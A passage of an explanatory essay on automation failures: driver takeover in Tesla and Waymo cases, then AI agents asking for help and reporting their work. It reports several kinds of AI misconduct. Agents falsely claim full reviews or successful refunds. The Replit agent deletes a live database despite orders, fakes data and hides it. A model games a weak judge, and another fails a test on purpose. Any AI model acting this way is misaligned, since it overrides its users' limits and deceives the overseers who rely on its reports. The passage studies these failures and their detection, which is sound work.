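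Switching off did not necessarily cause the crashes. With under a second left, keeping Autopilot on would have changed little unless it had also braked hard, and the report does not explain why it switched off. The more important failure came earlier. In the crashes with video, drivers could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all had their hands on the wheel.

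Tesla's software used the driver's hands as evidence of attention. In nine of the 11 crashes, it issued no alert about the driver's engagement until the last minute, and in four of those it issued none during that period of Autopilot use. The drivers passed this check but still did not respond to the hazard. The forward collision warning sounded in most of the 16 crashes, but only immediately before impact.

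NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a larger review, found the same pattern. It covers 109 crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path and investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

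In more than half of these crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. In a partly overlapping group of 135 crashes, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or began braking less than a second before impact. These crashes show that a driver can keep both hands on the wheel and still use none of the available time. Because the data cover only crashes, they cannot show how often drivers supervised Autopilot successfully.

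NHTSA also found 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident. Turning the wheel firmly enough switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered it. In 43 of these cases, the car crashed within five seconds. The drivers did not know they had been given control, so they did not begin to reorient themselves. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused their lane centring when the driver steered and then resumed it.

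Regulation 157 requires a car to detect its limit and ask the driver to take over. Level 2 cars don't have to do this, so the time available to take over depends entirely on the driver noticing the hazard first. Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in December 2023 after concluding that Autopilot's controls might in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that drivers must constantly supervise.

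### Asking someone who is not in the car

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to receive a takeover request, so Waymo's cars request help from remote assistants, who give guidance but do not drive. The assistants have more time to respond than a driver would because the car can stop and wait, although waiting cars can block a street, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. But the assistants have to understand the scene from a distance, and a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

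This happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, according to the NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

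The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car set off again and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off. Nobody was hurt and there was no crash.

The remote assistant's answer was wrong, and the car moved after receiving it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Its preliminary report does not describe what the assistant could see, how long the answer took or whether the car would have moved without it. The report also does not connect remote assistants with the other incidents in Austin, so this case cannot explain them.

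In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo vehicles passing school buses. In December, Waymo issued a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, which had a defect that could make a car pass a bus after slowing or stopping for it. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB has added another case, from 25 March 2026, to its investigation. On 9 November, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the affected vehicles.

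*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools have recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March. That would be consistent with an improvement, but cars could have passed buses without being cited.

A car could weigh the assistant's answer against its own evidence. Let p be the car's estimated probability that the signals are active, and e the assistant's error rate. If the assistant's errors are independent of the car's and equally likely whether or not the signals are active, then after a "no"

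P(active | "no") = p × e / [p × e + (1 − p)(1 − e)]

If the error rate were 2 per cent (an invented figure), a car that was 50 per cent sure should now put the probability at 2 per cent. One that was 90 per cent sure should still put it at about 16 per cent, which is far too high to drive past children. It could stay where it is and ask a second person. The car could also check the stop arms again just before moving, because the correct answer may change while the assistant is replying.

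### Asking a person or reaching a safe state unaided

A minimal-risk manoeuvre protects people when nobody responds to a takeover request, but stopping is not always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle, and one that stops outside a fire station can delay a fire engine. Regulation 157 lists possible stopping places, from an emergency lane to the car's own lane. To choose among them, the car needs much of the same perception as in normal driving, possibly with a failed sensor.

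| | Asking a person | Reaching a safe state unaided |
|---|---|---|
| What the system must detect about itself | That it is approaching a limit, early enough for a person to respond | That it can no longer continue, and which sensors and controls still work |
| What it must detect outside itself | Whether the person is available and has really taken over | A suitable place to stop, a clear path to it and the traffic behind |
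| What happens if it detects the problem late | The person gets control without time to understand the scene | The car brakes hard or stops in a bad place |
| Main weakness | Slow, inattentive or mistaken people | The manoeuvre may create a new hazard |

The two options work best together, but only if the system asks early enough to leave time for the manoeuvre should nobody respond:

t(hazard) ≥ t(detection) + t(waiting for a person) + t(manoeuvre)

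In the motorway example, waiting and stopping took 22 seconds. If the car detects the limit only 15 seconds ahead, it cannot wait ten seconds and then brake gently. It should immediately start slowing and alert the driver. Slowing down lets the car still stop safely and gives the driver more time to look around.

A car that has reached a safe state, as the Waymo car had when it stopped for the bus, can wait for better evidence before moving again. Neither option helps if the system detects the problem too late, as Uber's did in the Tempe crash.

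## Software agents that report failure or ask for help

Unlike a car on a motorway, a software agent can usually wait for an answer. An agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, edit files or send messages. It works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next action, and it can pause between steps without endangering anyone. But its operator is often busy with something else, and one wrong step can spoil everything that follows. If each step is right with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps are right is

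qⁿ

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. This underestimates success, because agents find and repair some of their mistakes. Still, a person who comes back after an hour needs a reliable account of what happened, and the agent writes that account. A cockpit alert comes from a sensor and a written rule, but an agent's report comes from the same model that did the work, so whatever caused a mistake in the work can also make the report wrong.

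Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how closely people watch Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That approach works only if users can tell when something has gone wrong.

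### Stopping to ask

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of interruptions, and in some of those cases the agent should probably have asked.

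These figures come from 500,000 sessions, and Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories. The agent asked more often when the work was harder, but as Anthropic points out, the figures don't show whether it asked at the right moments. To test this, researchers need tasks in which they know what is missing.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 such tasks by removing or obscuring information in existing programming and database problems. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague answered only those that addressed a real gap. The table gives the results for the database tasks, where success means solving the task in at least one of three attempts.

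| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than about a tenth when it had to ask.

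The success rates understate how good agents are at asking, because missing one gap fails the whole task. A model that finds each gap with a probability of 61 per cent finds all four gaps in 14 per cent of attempts. If it makes three attempts, it has a 36 per cent chance of finding all four in at least one of them. That 36 per cent is close to Claude Opus 4.6's score, so missed gaps can explain nearly all of its lost performance.

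Most of the gaps appeared only after the work had begun, so a round of questions at the start is not enough. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task description but no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent.

The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. By contrast, in 45 per cent of one category of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. Similarly, the computers on Air France 447 rejected the airspeed data but displayed no message about it.

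An agent that asks about everything would bury its operator in questions, much like an alarm flood. *HiL-Bench* therefore scores both the share of gaps an agent finds and the share of its questions that are useful. Trinh and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for each that did not, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. Leaving the final reward aside, a question with probability p of being useful is worth asking when

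0.3 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above 25 per cent. The model improved on tasks it had not seen, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. *CLEAT* (2026), another attempt to train agents to ask, separates the same two skills. Its agent asked about 86 per cent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84 per cent of cases, vague and complete together. An agent that always asked would score 100 per cent on the first measure and fail on every complete instruction.

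Newer models can do well when instructed to ask questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 software projects from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 per cent of the projects with no client contact, 49 per cent after asking questions and 75 per cent when given the full requirements. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67 per cent after asking questions. Because the instructions required the agents to seek clarification, these results measure how well the models ask questions, not whether they would have stopped to ask on their own.

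Li and colleagues also quizzed a separate copy of each agent on what the client wanted. When the copy answered correctly about a requirement, the finished code for that requirement passed its tests 86 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34 to 68 per cent when it answered wrongly. A short quiz before a long job could therefore give an early warning, if someone who knows the right answers has time to mark it.

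### Claims of finished work

Agents often report work that they have not done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five long review jobs, such as checking a payments service before release. All the files in each job would have fitted into the model's working memory. The researchers checked logs for the files each agent had opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent had read a single line unique to it.

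Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unopened in 68 per cent of 1,140 runs. A separate model classified what the agents wrote about these files in their final reports.

| Model | Runs with every file opened | Incomplete runs: gap admitted | Incomplete runs: gap not mentioned | Incomplete runs: full review claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
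| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs only) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a full review in another 409. Even if they also claimed a full review in all 366 complete runs, only 47 per cent of their claims were true.

The false claims also hid defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted some in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened everything. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77 per cent, but their readers knew that somebody still had to check the rest.

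These rates should not be applied to all agent work. The researchers made the jobs tedious because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the jobs mainly by testing them on a Claude Opus model. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied a more routine task, simulated customer service, with eight slightly older models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In the airline and retail conversations, the agent claimed success in almost half of the cases where it failed, for example by confirming a refund that was not in the database. Most conversations succeeded, so these false claims occurred in about one in ten conversations overall.

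In the telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, agents claimed success in only 3 per cent of failures. Advani suggests that such checks suppress false claims, but evidence from one domain cannot rule out other differences between the tasks as the cause.

Developers now track false claims of success in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. Hugobowne's notes in *Section 4a* on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview report a dramatic fall in misleading claims about the model's own actions. But according to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic's June card for the next version covered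 886 internal sessions and described a model that skipped easy checks and presented guesses as facts.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live company database. He had explicitly told it not to change any code. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) reports that the agent had also made up data. NDTV's *AI Tool Deletes Startup's Code, Then Covers It Up. CEO Issues Apology* reports that it falsely indicated that nothing was wrong.

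When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent told him, again wrongly, that a rollback would not work. The OECD entry calls the loss permanent, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand. The agent had first hidden the damage and then exaggerated it, and a user who believed the second report could have abandoned recoverable data. Lemkin thought that the agent had either invented the answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, it stated as fact something that a trial rollback could have tested.

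Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these changes relies on the agent reporting accurately, and separating the databases limits the damage an unreported mistake can do.

### Degraded service that nobody announced

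An agent can also get worse because of a fault in the service that runs it. In August and September 2025, three separate faults lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. The table combines Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), with details from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

| Fault | Main models affected | Duration |
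|---|---|---|
| The service sent some requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, with 16% of requests in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September |
| A wrong server setting corrupted some output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September at the latest |
| A compiler bug disturbed the selection of the most probable tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

Anthropic opened a public incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first fault began. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company found the causes only after many complaints from users. Until then, people received worse answers with no sign that anything had changed.

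Anthropic explained that its evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*). The recovery hid the fault, much as the China Airlines autopilot hid the loss of an engine by correcting for it. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults had appeared. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

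Average scores are also poor at detecting rare faults. Suppose a model normally gets 80 per cent of 1,000 test questions right. Chance alone moves that score by about 1.3 points (one standard error). A fault that ruins 1 per cent of answers lowers the score by only 0.8 points, which is less than the chance variation, but it ruins 10,000 answers in a million. Engineers could catch it with a much larger test or by checking for its symptoms, such as characters from the wrong alphabet.

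Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, but had similar trouble the next spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in quality in March and April 2026 to three changes in the product around the model. One was a bug in sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software should have cleared the agent's old reasoning once, but cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. An agent in this state can't reliably explain those choices. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and engineers needed more than a week to find it.

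Another of the changes lowered the default amount of reasoning. Anthropic did announce this one in a message inside the product, and later added notices that users could raise the setting. Most users kept the lower default, and the company restored the old one after complaints.

Users can sometimes detect a decline in an agent's performance from their own records. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching before it acted to editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she reported fit the causes Anthropic found.

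### Training a model to confess

Ordinary training can reward a report for looking good. If the grader sees only the final answer, a convincing claim of success may earn as much as real success, just as many benchmarks reward a guess over "I don't know". OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the two aims. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in these steps:

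1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward covers correctness, helpfulness, style and safety.
2. A further message asks it for a confession. This is a second text that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness.
4. That score affects only the confession. Admitting a violation costs the answer nothing, and an honest admission earns a reward.

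OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. This is easy to misread as the share of violations that stayed hidden, which is larger:

P(no confession | violation) = 4.4% / P(violation)

If the model broke instructions in 20 per cent of cases, it hid 22 per cent of its violations, compared with about 9 per cent if it broke them in half of cases. In some tests that invited cheating, the confessions reported nearly 90 per cent of violations, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*.

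*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that although a model could also learn to deceive the judge of its confessions, honesty is usually the easier way to earn the judge's reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10 per cent chance of passing and a trick has a 50 per cent chance, so training favours the trick. Even if a false confession would also fool its judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That is likely, because the model can point to the trick.

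OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the judge more and more often. The same weak judge also graded the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its violations. This is good evidence for the argument when a violation is easy to point out, but weaker evidence when a violation is hard to prove.

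In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model much more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction, where before it had often said it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which a model that scored above 50 per cent would not be deployed and so had a reason to fail on purpose. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers without saying why.

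A model can confess only to problems it has detected. OpenAI found that almost all the violations that confessions missed came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not detected. Unopened files are easier to report, because the agent's context records which files it opened. A misread requirement is harder, because the model would check its work against the same misreading. It cannot report a compiler bug if nothing in its context reveals the bug. Barak and colleagues add that a confession may omit problems nobody thought to ask about, which a model's written reasoning sometimes shows.

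Confessions also come after the agent has acted. If Replit's agent had made one, Lemkin might have learned sooner what had happened, but the agent would already have deleted the database.

OpenAI had earlier tried a more direct remedy. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company trained a later model, GPT-5 Thinking, on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues note that the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews. Those reviews could have been completed, so the training on impossible tasks may not have carried over to them. The benchmark examined only the agents' ordinary final reports, so the result is not evidence against confessions.

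### Checks that do not rely on the agent's word

A common way to monitor agents is to have a second language model read the record of a session and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service conversations, using several kinds of prompt. Even with the full task specification, none distinguished true from false successes with an AUROC above 65 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success, and false successes end with such messages.

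A much simpler program, trained on word patterns in labelled conversations, reached 83 per cent on tasks outside its training data. When it flagged the same number of conversations as the best judge, it found four to eight times as many false successes. But it needs labelled failures from the same kind of work, and it may stop working when the model or the task changes.

Checking the result itself is better. A query to the database shows whether a refund exists, and a test shows whether a program gives the right output, but such checks cover only what somebody thought to test. In *SWE-Clar*, the acceptance tests cover the client's hidden requirements because the researchers knew them all in advance. An operator who left a requirement out of the instructions may also have left it out of the tests. Barak and colleagues point out that a model in training can also learn to write code that passes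 the tests without doing what the user wanted.

Logs record what the agent did, and software can use them to write the factual part of a status report. For a file review, the report could read "Opened 31 of 48 files. Ran 14 tests: 12 passed, 2 failed," with the agent's own summary underneath. At Three Mile Island, the equivalent would have been a sensor on the valve instead of a light that showed only the command sent to it.

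Such a display would have exposed every false claim of a full review in Smyth and colleagues' experiment, because their software calculated the same count. But it would not show how carefully the agent had read the files. In 18 per cent of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. Even when an agent had read every line needed to identify a planted defect, it failed to report the defect 17 per cent of the time.
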